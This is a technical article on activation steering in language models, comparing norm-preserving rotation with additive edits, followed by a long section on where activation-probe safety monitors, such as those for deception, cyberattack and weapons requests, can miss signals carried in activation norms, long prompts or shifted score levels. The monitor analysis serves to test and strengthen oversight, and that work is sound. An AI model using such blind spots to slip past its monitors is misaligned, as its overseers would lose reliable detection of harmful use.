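In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) were early to argue that edits to activations should preserve their norms, having found that activations in the same layer had similar norms in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They illustrated the problem with additive edits using a method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. With a coefficient of 15, the method changed whether Llama 2 7B answered correctly on only 8.6 per cent of TruthfulQA questions. With a coefficient of 200, it did so on 34.2 per cent, but more answers went from right to wrong (20.1 per cent) than from wrong to right (14.2 per cent).

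Their own method trains a probe with weights w to separate truthful from untruthful activations. It reflects an untruthful activation to the other side of the probe's boundary, which keeps the norm:

h_ref = h − 2(w·h)w/‖w‖²

A small neural network then predicts the angle a by which the activation should turn. If b is the angle between h and h_ref, the edited activation is

h_new = ( sin a · h_ref + sin(b − a) · h )/sin b

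This is a rotation in the plane that contains h and w. The predicted angle is essential, since the full method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 29.6 to 51.8 per cent, while reflection alone reached only 30.1. Reflection probably changes the activation's direction too little. An activation with a cosine of −0.05 to w turns by less than 6 degrees.

The additive method scored 33.7 per cent, but this comparison doesn't isolate rotation, because the rotation method also learns an angle for each token and leaves alone any activation that its probe classifies as truthful, while the additive method adds a fixed vector. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed (13.71 to 13.72), perhaps because the rotation method edited that text very little. Pham and Nguyen also tested a network that learns what to add to each activation, and it too scored 33.7 per cent, but it has to predict thousands of numbers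 per token, while the rotation network predicts only one.

Vu and Nguyen rotate within a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is the steering direction, and the other, b₂, captures how that direction varies across layers. If h_P is the part of the activation in this plane, the edit is

h_new = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖ (cos φ · b₁ + sin φ · b₂)

where φ is the target angle. They apply it to the normalised input of every block, so the residual stream itself keeps its original value until the blocks' altered writes reach it. In one test, they steered models between sadness and happiness. The happiness score of the answers was low at 0 degrees, rose until 140 and fell again between 290 and 310. When asked how it felt, a model replied that it was "just numb" at 0 degrees and "full of joy" at 230.

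They argue that an angle is easier to choose than an additive coefficient, because it has a fixed range and doesn't depend on the activation's norm, which grows with depth. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't mean that rotation steers better. When they tuned both methods to reduce refusals, addition and rotation had identical scores on one standard measure in all six models. Their derivation implies that the results should be similar, since addition followed by normalisation is a rotation.

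Another of their comparisons shows that keeping the norm doesn't by itself prevent damage to a model's output. When they rotated Gemma 2 9B's activations in the plane containing the activation and the steering direction, the perplexity of the generated text reached 35.1 at the worst angle, compared with 2.3 in the fixed plane. Both rotations keep the norm, but they turn the whole activation by very different amounts. If a tenth of an activation's length lies in the fixed plane, even a half turn within that plane moves the whole activation by only 11.5 degrees. In the other plane, a target of 0 degrees turns the entire activation onto the steering direction.

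You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, use that second kind of plane but move each activation only part of the way. If θ is the angle between h and s, and t is a number between 0 and 1, then

h_new = ‖h‖ ( sin((1 − t)θ) · ĥ + sin(tθ) · s )/sin θ

At t = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at t = 1 it points along s. A gate sets t for each token, usually to 0 if the activation's direction is already close enough to s. *Steering Geometry* (2026) has since used this method to steer models towards various human values.

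On TruthfulQA, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice accuracy from 34.2 to 50.0 per cent, compared with 36.0 for an additive vector. It also improved written answers. You et al. attribute the improvement to keeping the norm, but the two methods also differ in their gating and in how far they rotate activations. In their comparison without a gate, rotation was still 8 to 10 points more accurate at an equal loss of effective rank, a measure of how many directions the activations occupy. But an equal loss of rank needn't mean an equal change in angle.

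Strong rotation can also make a model's answers uninformative. You and colleagues gradually raised the maximum value of t in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The share of informative answers was 91.7 per cent at half strength but only 11.7 per cent at full strength, although every activation kept its norm.

### Six methods at matched angles

Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of angle and norm. They used the seven models and four datasets from their probe experiments, which had found truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment almost entirely in direction. For each model and dataset, they computed one steering direction from 256 pairs of texts. They then steered at 75 per cent of the model's depth, in one of six ways:

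| Method | What is the same for every token | Keeps the norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Coefficient α | No |
| Addition, then renormalisation | Coefficient α | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Change in angle | Yes |
| Matched addition | Final cosine γ | No |
| Rotation to a set cosine | Final cosine γ | Yes |
| Rotation with rescaling | Final cosine γ and norm factor β | Only if β = 1 |

For the three methods that don't fix the final cosine, they adjusted the strength until the average cosine matched the target. They measured the steered behaviour on each dataset, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

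Addition with and without renormalisation gave similar task scores and perplexity at every strength, which is evidence against the idea that addition does its damage by changing the norm. Rotation by a fixed angle also keeps the norm, but it caused much higher perplexity than renormalised addition at high cosines. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to differences in how far each token's activation turns. The attention sink is probably part of the explanation, since fixed-angle rotation turns its activation as far as any other token's.

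The norm mattered more when every token had the same final cosine. Matched addition and rotation to a set cosine produce activations with exactly the same direction, and they behaved similarly at low cosines. At high cosines, matched addition usually had much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy. It also lengthens the activation by a factor of

√( (1 − c²)/(1 − γ²) )

For an activation that starts at right angles to s, this is 1.05 at a cosine of 0.3 and 1.40 at 0.7.

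To test the norm's effect directly, they held the cosine fixed and varied β. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's and the change in task score in percentage points, averaged over models and datasets.

| Cosine γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task change, β = 1.0 | Task change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
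| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, increasing the norm by 20 per cent cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and it did so in every run. Task scores varied by at most 2.5 points across the four values of β. The norm therefore affects fluency far more than it affects the steered behaviour.

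The improvement at a cosine of 0.7 has little practical use, because a model at 84 times its normal perplexity is as broken as one at 152 times, and the task gain is smaller than at 0.3. Most of the available gain comes at 0.3, where keeping the norm fixed instead of letting it grow makes almost no difference. The choice of angle therefore matters much more than the choice of norm.

Some newer evidence favours rotation. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), which steers models away from harmful answers, rotation worked better than a matched additive update that didn't preserve the norm. The comparison depends on how the two were matched. If each moves the activation by half its norm, measured along the arc for rotation and along a perpendicular line for addition, rotation turns it by 28.6 degrees and addition by 26.6. The result is compatible with Aparin and Gaintseva's, because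 they found a clear benefit from a larger norm only at high cosines.

### Does a larger norm give more capacity?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm partly determines how much information it can hold. If a steered concept takes up a large share of a fixed norm, less room remains for the context the model needs to write fluently. A larger norm would leave more room for that context.

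This can't be true of the input the next block receives, because all seven models normalise that input, so it is the same at β = 1 and β = 1.2. Since normalisation removes overall scale, multiplying a steered activation by 1.2 only has the effect of dividing every later write at that position by 1.2.

A simple experiment would separate the two explanations. It enlarges the steered activation by 20 per cent and multiplies every later write at that position by 1.2. The activation then stays 20 per cent longer through the rest of the model, but its weight relative to the later writes doesn't change. If a greater length provides capacity, perplexity should still improve. If only the relative weight matters, the improvement should disappear, and keeping the original norm while dividing the later writes by 1.2 should reproduce all of it.

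For these models, the algebra predicts that only the relative weight matters, so the experiment would mainly check the code. Steering after the last block is an even easier check. No later block adds to the activation, so β can't affect the output, apart from rounding errors.

The capacity explanation is still partly right, because strong rotation shrinks everything in the activation except the steered concept. If an activation starts at right angles to the concept's direction, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 with that direction shrinks the rest of the activation to 71 per cent of its original length. What later layers add then outweighs the original content more than it normally would. Scaling the rotated activation up by a factor of 1.40 restores the original balance, and matched addition does this automatically.

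A larger norm could also help for a different reason. Later blocks receive an unfamiliar input after strong steering, so their writes may be faulty, and a longer activation dilutes them. Two further tests could distinguish these possibilities:

- **Try larger values of β.** If the benefit comes from restoring the balance, perplexity at a cosine of 0.7 should be lowest near β = 1.40. If it comes from diluting faulty writes, perplexity should keep falling beyond that, until the model loses too much of the later blocks' useful work.
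- **Replace the later writes with those from an unsteered run.** These writes aren't faulty, so diluting them shouldn't help. If a larger β still lowers perplexity, restoring the balance is the better explanation.

Aparin and Gaintseva tried no β above 1.2, so their results fit both. They also steered at only one depth. Earlier layers have more writes after them, so the norm should have a larger effect there.

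### How steering redirects attention

At a cosine of 0.7, perplexity was very high even with the best norm in these experiments. One reason is probably that attention heads receive normalised activations, so changing β at the steered layer can't undo rotation's effect on the attention scores in the next block.

In terms of the normalised activations x, the score between tokens i and j is xᵢᵀAxⱼ, where the matrix A combines the head's query and key weights. Suppose steering rotates every token from right angles to a cosine of γ with s. Leaving position encoding aside, the part of the new score that depends on token j is

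d ( (1 − γ²) pᵢᵀApⱼ + γ√(1 − γ²) sᵀApⱼ )

The other terms are the same for every token j, so they cancel in the softmax. The first term is the original match between the two tokens, scaled by 1 − γ². The second is a new bias toward certain tokens, which doesn't depend on token i's query.

At a cosine of 0.3, the original match keeps 91 per cent of its strength, but at 0.7 it keeps only 51 per cent. Suppose an attention head gives one token a score 6 higher than 99 equally scored others. That token receives 80 per cent of the attention. If the difference shrinks to 51 per cent, the token receives only 18 per cent of the attention, even before the new preference has any effect.

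Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied the new preference on its own by steering queries instead of the residual stream. They add a multiple λ of a vector r to every query in a head. If kⱼ is the key of token j and m is the number of coordinates in each key, the score changes by

λ(r·kⱼ)/√m

Only differences between tokens matter, so steering shifts attention between tokens a and b according to r·(k_a − k_b). If r is at right angles to all such differences, steering has no effect on the model, because queries influence it only through attention. When Luo and colleagues removed the main directions along which keys vary, the model recovered its other abilities but steering almost stopped working. This happened even when the removed directions accounted for just 20 per cent of the variance.

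Their solution is to block only some of these shifts. For each head, they collect the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80 per cent of the attention on ordinary tasks, and call these focus tokens. In texts of 100 to 360 tokens, there were typically no more than about 15. They then take the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of all other tokens, and find the main directions U of these differences. The new steering vector is

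r_new = r − UUᵀr

The projection approximately preserves the balance of attention between focus tokens and the rest, though steering can still shift attention within each group. They apply the projection to the 20 per cent of heads where steering would disturb that balance most, and use the original vectors elsewhere.

A focus token may not be informative. In a head with an attention sink, the sink alone may receive more than 80 per cent of the attention. The projection then mostly preserves the sink, and with it the head's ability to add almost nothing to the output.

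In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary query steering raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.1 to 66.1, and the projected version raised it to 65.9. Average accuracy on four unrelated benchmarks fell by 55 per cent with ordinary query steering and by 7 per cent with the projection. These losses are probably larger than in careful use, because Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength for its steering effect alone. In the same comparison, Angular Steering reduced average accuracy by 16 per cent and residual-stream addition reduced it by 66 per cent. But addition also steered more strongly, so the comparison doesn't establish that rotation reduces accuracy less than addition for the same steering effect.

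The benefit is easiest to see with a harmless behaviour. They steered the model to wrap its answers in quotation marks while it looked up a fact hidden in a long text. The table gives the percentages of answers formatted correctly and facts retrieved.

| Measure | Steering | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Query steering | 88.5 | 65.5 | 36.4 |
| Formatting | With projection | 84.6 | 79.8 | 71.6 |
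| Retrieval | None | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Retrieval | Query steering | 99.5 | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Retrieval | With projection | 99.8 | 95.0 | 88.2 |

In short texts the projection weakens steering slightly and brings almost no benefit, but in long texts it improves both measures, probably because many more irrelevant tokens compete for attention. These results come from one formatting task in one model. The projection also doesn't transfer directly to the residual stream, where a change affects queries, keys, values and feed-forward blocks at once.

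### Choosing the angle and the norm

These results suggest choosing the angle first and the norm second:

1. Start with a harmless behaviour that is easy to score, such as a cheerful tone or answers in quotation marks. Compute s at one layer, and leave tokens with extreme norms out of both the calculation and the steering.
2. Measure the cosine between s and the activations of texts that already show the behaviour. A target far above this range asks for activations that the model rarely produces.
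3. Keep β at 1 and raise γ in small steps, for example from 0.05 to 0.5. Score the behaviour on new prompts at each step.
4. Measure fluency separately at each step. Useful measures are perplexity on ordinary text, the variety of words in the answers and retrieval from a long prompt. A single combined score could hide a model that shows the behaviour but can no longer write.
5. Discard the angles at which fluency breaks down. For the others, try several values of β between 0.9 and 1.5, including √((1 − c²)/(1 − γ²)) for a typical token. At low cosines, expect little difference.
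6. Repeat the best setting with random directions at the same γ and β, and compare it with a tuned additive vector. If addition does as well on both measures, rotation offers convenience and not better steering.
7. Report the layer, the steered tokens, γ, β and both sets of scores. If β barely affects the behaviour, choose it for fluency alone.

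## What monitors built on directions can miss

A monitor scores a model's activations while people use the model, and flags them when the score passes a threshold. Many monitors look for a single direction, so they could miss information in the activations' norm, depending on how they calculate the score.

### Three detectors on the same activations

A raw projection is the dot product of the activation with a unit vector w. A cosine detector divides this dot product by the activation's norm. A third common detector is a probe, here a logistic regression trained on standardised activations. The table applies all three to two-dimensional activations, with w = (1, 0). The probe standardises using means of (10, 50) and standard deviations of (5, 40), and its weights are (1, −1).

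| Activation | Norm | Raw projection | Cosine | Standardised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 17.3) | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| (10, 99.5) | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | −1.24 |
| (20, 34.6) | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 2.38 |

The raw projection gives the first two activations the same score, although one points fairly close to w and the other is long and almost perpendicular to it. The cosine separates those two, but it is the same for the first and third, even though the third is twice as long.

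The probe separates all three, but not because of the standardising. In terms of raw activations, its score is 0.2h₁ − 0.025h₂ − 0.75, so it also uses the second coordinate. Any linear probe on standardised activations is also a linear probe on raw ones, and the norm still affects this probe's score.

Raw projections are also unreliable when some tokens have massive activations. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. A token of norm 3,000 can therefore have a raw projection of 47 by chance, while an ordinary token of norm 30 can't score above 30 even if it points exactly along w. If the monitor uses the highest score in a text and the chance projection is positive, this one token sets the score of every text, and the monitor misses ordinary tokens that point along w.

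### When a linear probe can read the norm

The probe in the table depends on the second coordinate being positive. If that coordinate changes sign in the first two rows, the scores become 1.68 and 3.74, and the longer activation gets the higher score instead of the lower one.

A linear probe can read the norm if the activations share a common direction m. Suppose one class has norm 20 and the other has norm 30, and in both classes the cosine with m averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The projections onto m are then about 10 ± 1 and 15 ± 1.5. If the projections in each class are normally distributed, a threshold of 12 classifies 98 per cent of the activations correctly.

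Now suppose that the activations point evenly in all directions, so that the two classes form shells of radius 20 and 30 around the origin. Along any direction, both classes have projections centred on zero, and the only difference is that the outer shell's projections are more spread out. A linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and even with the best threshold it is right only about 55 per cent of the time. A cosine detector does no better than guessing, although the norm alone separates the classes perfectly.

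Real activations usually lie between these extremes. Adding the norm as an extra input covers both cases:

score = w·ĥ + a log‖h‖ + b

The logarithm suits norms that differ by factors, because doubling the norm always adds the same amount to the score. If only a middle range of norms is suspicious, the score must also include the square of log‖h‖.

A non-linear probe can compute the norm. For example, a quadratic probe adds a term hᵀWh to the linear score, and this term equals ‖h‖² when W is the identity matrix. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a quadratic probe on activations from Mistral Small 3.1 24B, using four datasets in which a model lies for different reasons. Its average AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

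This is weak evidence that the norm is useless for detecting lies. Both averages are worse than chance because the probes were trained on other kinds of lie and didn't transfer. New probes trained within each dataset, on activations from a follow-up question, averaged 0.93. The quadratic probe also used a restricted W, which may not represent the full norm, and it was trained on single tokens but applied to averages over whole answers. If the activations at 100 tokens each have norm 20 and their average pairwise cosine is 0.25, the norm of their mean is about 10. A monitor that uses the norm should calculate it for each token before averaging.

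A small neural network can also approximate the norm, so comparing its accuracy with a linear probe's is a test for shells that takes little compute. Jiang compared the two on tasks where models track a changing state. The network was at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe, so those activations probably contained little that a linear probe would miss.

### The argument that little is missed

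Theory gives good reason to expect direction-based monitors to miss little. In a pre-norm model, every block and the final output step receive normalised activations, so an activation's norm can influence behaviour only by determining how far later writes turn the activation. A difference in norm that affects behaviour should therefore appear as a difference in direction at some later layer, where a monitor can find it.

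The first step holds for standard Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It fails for any model whose blocks receive the raw residual stream, as OLMo 2's apparently do. The second step follows from the algebra of the residual stream, but "some later layer" may come after the one the monitor reads. A monitor that reads a single middle layer could miss a norm that changes the direction only near the model's last layers.

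The difference in direction also has to be consistent across texts. Suppose a later block adds a write of length 5 at right angles to two activations of norm 20 and 40. If the write always points along the same direction u, the cosines with u are 0.24 and 0.12, and a detector for u can separate the two. If the write points in a different direction in each text, no fixed direction separates them, and finding the difference requires comparing the activation before and after the write.

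Even a consistent signal may not be linear. Dividing by the norm doesn't remove onion representations, but they can't be read with any single direction. Entropy neurons turn the activation consistently, but toward directions that the output matrix maps to roughly zero, so a monitor that checks only the directions that affect the logits would miss them.

Finally, the argument covers only norms that affect what the model does. A monitor can also use signals that don't, such as the norm after the last block, which normalisation discards before the model computes its logits. The GPT-2 hallucination study found only a weak link between such a signal and hallucinations, but the argument doesn't rule out stronger links elsewhere.

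So the conclusion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the architecture alone. The best evidence for it is that probes using only the norm perform near chance on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, though deception and misuse still need to be tested separately.

### How recent monitors treat the norm

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash that informed this system. The simplest probe in the paper averages the raw projection over all tokens, so each token's contribution to the score scales with the norm of its activation.

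The probe they selected for further study is more complex. It passes each activation from the middle layer through a small neural network, takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The paper describes no normalisation step for this probe, and the network is written without bias terms, so doubling an activation's length doubles the network's output. The network can also estimate the norm of activations on a shell. Two of its units can together compute |a·h| for a direction a, and the average of |a·h| over many directions is proportional to ‖h‖. With 100 units, enough for 50 random directions, the typical error would be about 11 per cent.

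AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, designed another of their probes, which begins with LayerNorm and so removes the norm. Its weighted test error was 2.53 per cent, compared with 2.64 for the selected probe, a difference that was not statistically significant. A monitor without access to the norm therefore did about as well as one with it, though the two probes differ in too many other ways for this to be a test of the norm.

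How the probe combined scores across tokens mattered far more. The averaging probe missed 13.7 per cent of attacks in short prompts but 99.1 per cent of those in very long ones, because a short request hardly changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe that used the highest running average of the same linear scores missed only 1.7 per cent of attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 13.6 per cent of harmless long prompts. False alarms are more likely in long texts because every token is another chance for a high score. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, 59 per cent of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would contain at least one. A few tokens with unusually large norms can make this problem worse for any monitor that uses raw activations.

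Anthropic's monitor checks conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads the activations of all layers at once, joined into one long vector. The probe passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a classifier that uses more compute. The paper doesn't state whether the probe normalises activations first. If it doesn't, layers whose activations have larger norms have more influence for the same weights. Reading every layer addresses one weakness in the argument above, because the probe doesn't stop at a layer before a norm's effect appears. Probes on fewer layers performed worse, but the experiment doesn't show whether norms contributed to the difference.

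Some probes are trained on scores averaged over 16 tokens, because otherwise one token with a spuriously high activation could flag a whole conversation. Averaging works for moderate spikes but not extreme ones, so it doesn't replace checking for tokens with extreme norms. Suppose the threshold is zero and 15 tokens score −1. If the remaining token scores 10, the average is −0.3 and the conversation isn't flagged. If it scores 40, the average is 1.6 and the conversation is still flagged.

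Other monitors also keep the norm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reads the residual stream before normalisation. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which tries to predict when a robot will fail, projects activations onto a unit-length direction. The activations themselves aren't rescaled, so a longer one still gets a larger score. The paper also tests a logistic probe on standardised activations.

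Standardising activations is common in probes for deception and misalignment. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) uses it to prevent differences in scale between coordinates from affecting the results. This works, but it doesn't remove differences in length between activations. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also standardise in *AgentDecept*, where they look for misleading reports by AI agents that carry out everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. They run the finished transcript through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probe its activations rather than the agent's own, using the highest score of any token that the agent wrote. Any signal in the norm would therefore come from how the second model processes the text.

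Persona monitors measure how strongly a model shows a trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages the activations over an answer and takes the raw dot product with a trait's direction. It interprets a higher score as closer alignment with the trait, but activations with a larger norm would also raise a positive score. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction linked to a model's default assistant persona and finds that some ordinary conversations move the model away from it. If raw projections are used to track such a drift, a falling score could mean that the activations have turned or that their norm has shrunk. Plotting the norm and the cosine as well would help distinguish these changes.

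### Hallucination detectors with and without the norm

The closest thing to a comparison comes from hallucination detectors, some of which remove the norm while others use it as an input. Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, applies LayerNorm to the activation at each layer and measures the cosine between neighbouring layers. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3 8B, the detector had an AUROC of 75.5 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent without LayerNorm.

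This doesn't show that removing the norm helps. A cosine ignores length, so LayerNorm can change these cosines only by subtracting the mean and applying its learned gain and bias. The norm could still affect the detector's other inputs, which include the activations, but LayerNorm also makes training on those easier by keeping all layers at a similar scale. The test set is also small. If it contains 15 per cent of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, with one answer each, the standard error of each AUROC is about 4 points. Growth in the norm would have been the more direct test, but Badu lists it as a comparison method without reporting a result.

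The detector also retains some information about the norm. If a layer adds a write of length 5 at right angles to an activation of norm 20, the cosine between the activations before and after the write is 0.970. If the activation has norm 40, the cosine is 0.992. Comparing neighbouring layers therefore recovers the size of the activation relative to the write, which is the part of the norm that a pre-norm model can use.

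The detector in *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) uses the norm and other summary statistics of each layer's activation, such as its mean, standard deviation and largest value. It also uses how the norm changes with depth and how confident the model is in its next token. None of these inputs specifies the activation's direction, yet the detector had an AUROC of more than 98 per cent on two English benchmarks, with both Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

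In one of the benchmarks behind this result, the correct answers came from the TriviaQA dataset and the false ones from the small model Gemma 2 2B. A detector could do well by recognising which answers Gemma wrote, for example from their length or style, without detecting falsehood. This weakens what is, at face value, the strongest evidence that direction-based monitors miss something. A fair test would use true and false answers from the same model.

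Their ablations remove parts of the detector but never the norm alone. Deleting the norm from the list of inputs wouldn't be enough, because the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the coordinates determine it:

‖h‖² = d(μ² + σ²)

To remove the norm, one has to rescale the activations before calculating any statistics.

A third detector is sensitive to the norm by accident. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) compares activations between layers by cosine, but first applies softmax to each activation, and softmax depends on scale. It turns (2, 1, 0) into (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), but (4, 2, 0) into (0.87, 0.12, 0.02). The cosine between the two results is 0.97, although the original vectors have the same direction. A positive massive activation would take almost all of the weight, and the comparison would then depend on one coordinate.

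None of these studies measures how much the norm adds to a hallucination detector. The numbers can't be compared across them either, because the datasets and the sources of the answers differ.

### Testing a monitor for this blind spot

A direct test trains the same kind of probe on the same examples with four different inputs:

- the raw activation h
- the direction ĥ, multiplied by the average norm in the training data
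- that rescaled direction together with log‖h‖
- log‖h‖ alone

Each version needs its own regularisation strength. The comparison between the second and third versions matters most, because comparing only raw and normalised activations could miss a signal in shells, which a linear probe can't read from either. If log‖h‖ comes from single tokens, the test should exclude tokens with massive activations or report results with and without them.

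The next step is to give every version the same false-alarm rate on harmless data and compare how many real cases each one catches. AUROC isn't enough, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Zhang and colleagues report a high AUROC of 0.979, but their probe caught only 18.9 per cent of positive examples at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 56.8 per cent at a rate of 2 per cent. Two monitors with slightly different false-alarm rates could therefore catch very different numbers of cases for reasons unrelated to the norm.

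Measuring a low false-alarm rate also requires many harmless examples. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their experiments so that each classifier refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. If a classifier raises ten false alarms on 10,000 harmless examples, its measured rate is 0.1 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent.

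Researchers should report results separately for at least the start of the prompt, the rest of the prompt, and the early and late parts of the answer. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms depend heavily on token position. The signal can depend on position too, as in *Ulterior Motives*, where signs of misalignment were concentrated in the early tokens. If adding the norm helps only when all positions are pooled, the probe may be using the norm to infer a token's position.

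The final step is to apply the monitor to different data, such as longer texts, other languages or new topics, without changing the threshold. Suppose the raw scores of harmless texts average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If activations in another language are 20 per cent longer but point in the same directions, the average rises to 6, the standard deviation to 2.4 and the false-alarm rate to 6.4 per cent. The change in length would not affect a probe on normalised activations.

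A monitor can fail on new data because it ranks examples poorly or because its scores have shifted relative to the old threshold. Reporting the AUROC as well as the results at that threshold helps to distinguish the two. Moustafa and colleagues tested a projection onto the difference between class means at an early layer. It had an AUROC of 0.62 on each of two datasets, but at a fixed threshold it caught 97 per cent of the lies in one and none in the other. It ranked examples equally poorly in both, so the difference probably came from a shift in the overall level of the scores. Changes in norm may have caused this shift, and repeating the test with normalised activations would check that.

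Rescaling the new data separately can correct such a shift. Alansari and colleagues found that a scaler fitted to English features distorted Arabic ones, so they mapped each language's features separately onto a standard bell curve. This requires a batch of examples from the new language before the monitor can run. It also hides real differences in level between languages, such as a rise in every feature caused by the model hallucinating more in Arabic.

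The software settings also need to match those used to train the probe. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran a model at a different numerical precision, the probe's AUROC fell by between 0.02 and 0.16. A drop that large could easily hide any effect of the norm.

If adding log‖h‖ catches more cases at the same false-alarm rate, the norm may still be only a proxy for a simpler property, such as length, language or word frequency. Matching the positive and harmless examples on these properties would test this. If the improvement survives the matching and also appears on new data, that is good evidence that a direction-only monitor was missing something. If it disappears, the simpler property is a safer input than the norm, because people can check directly whether it has changed.
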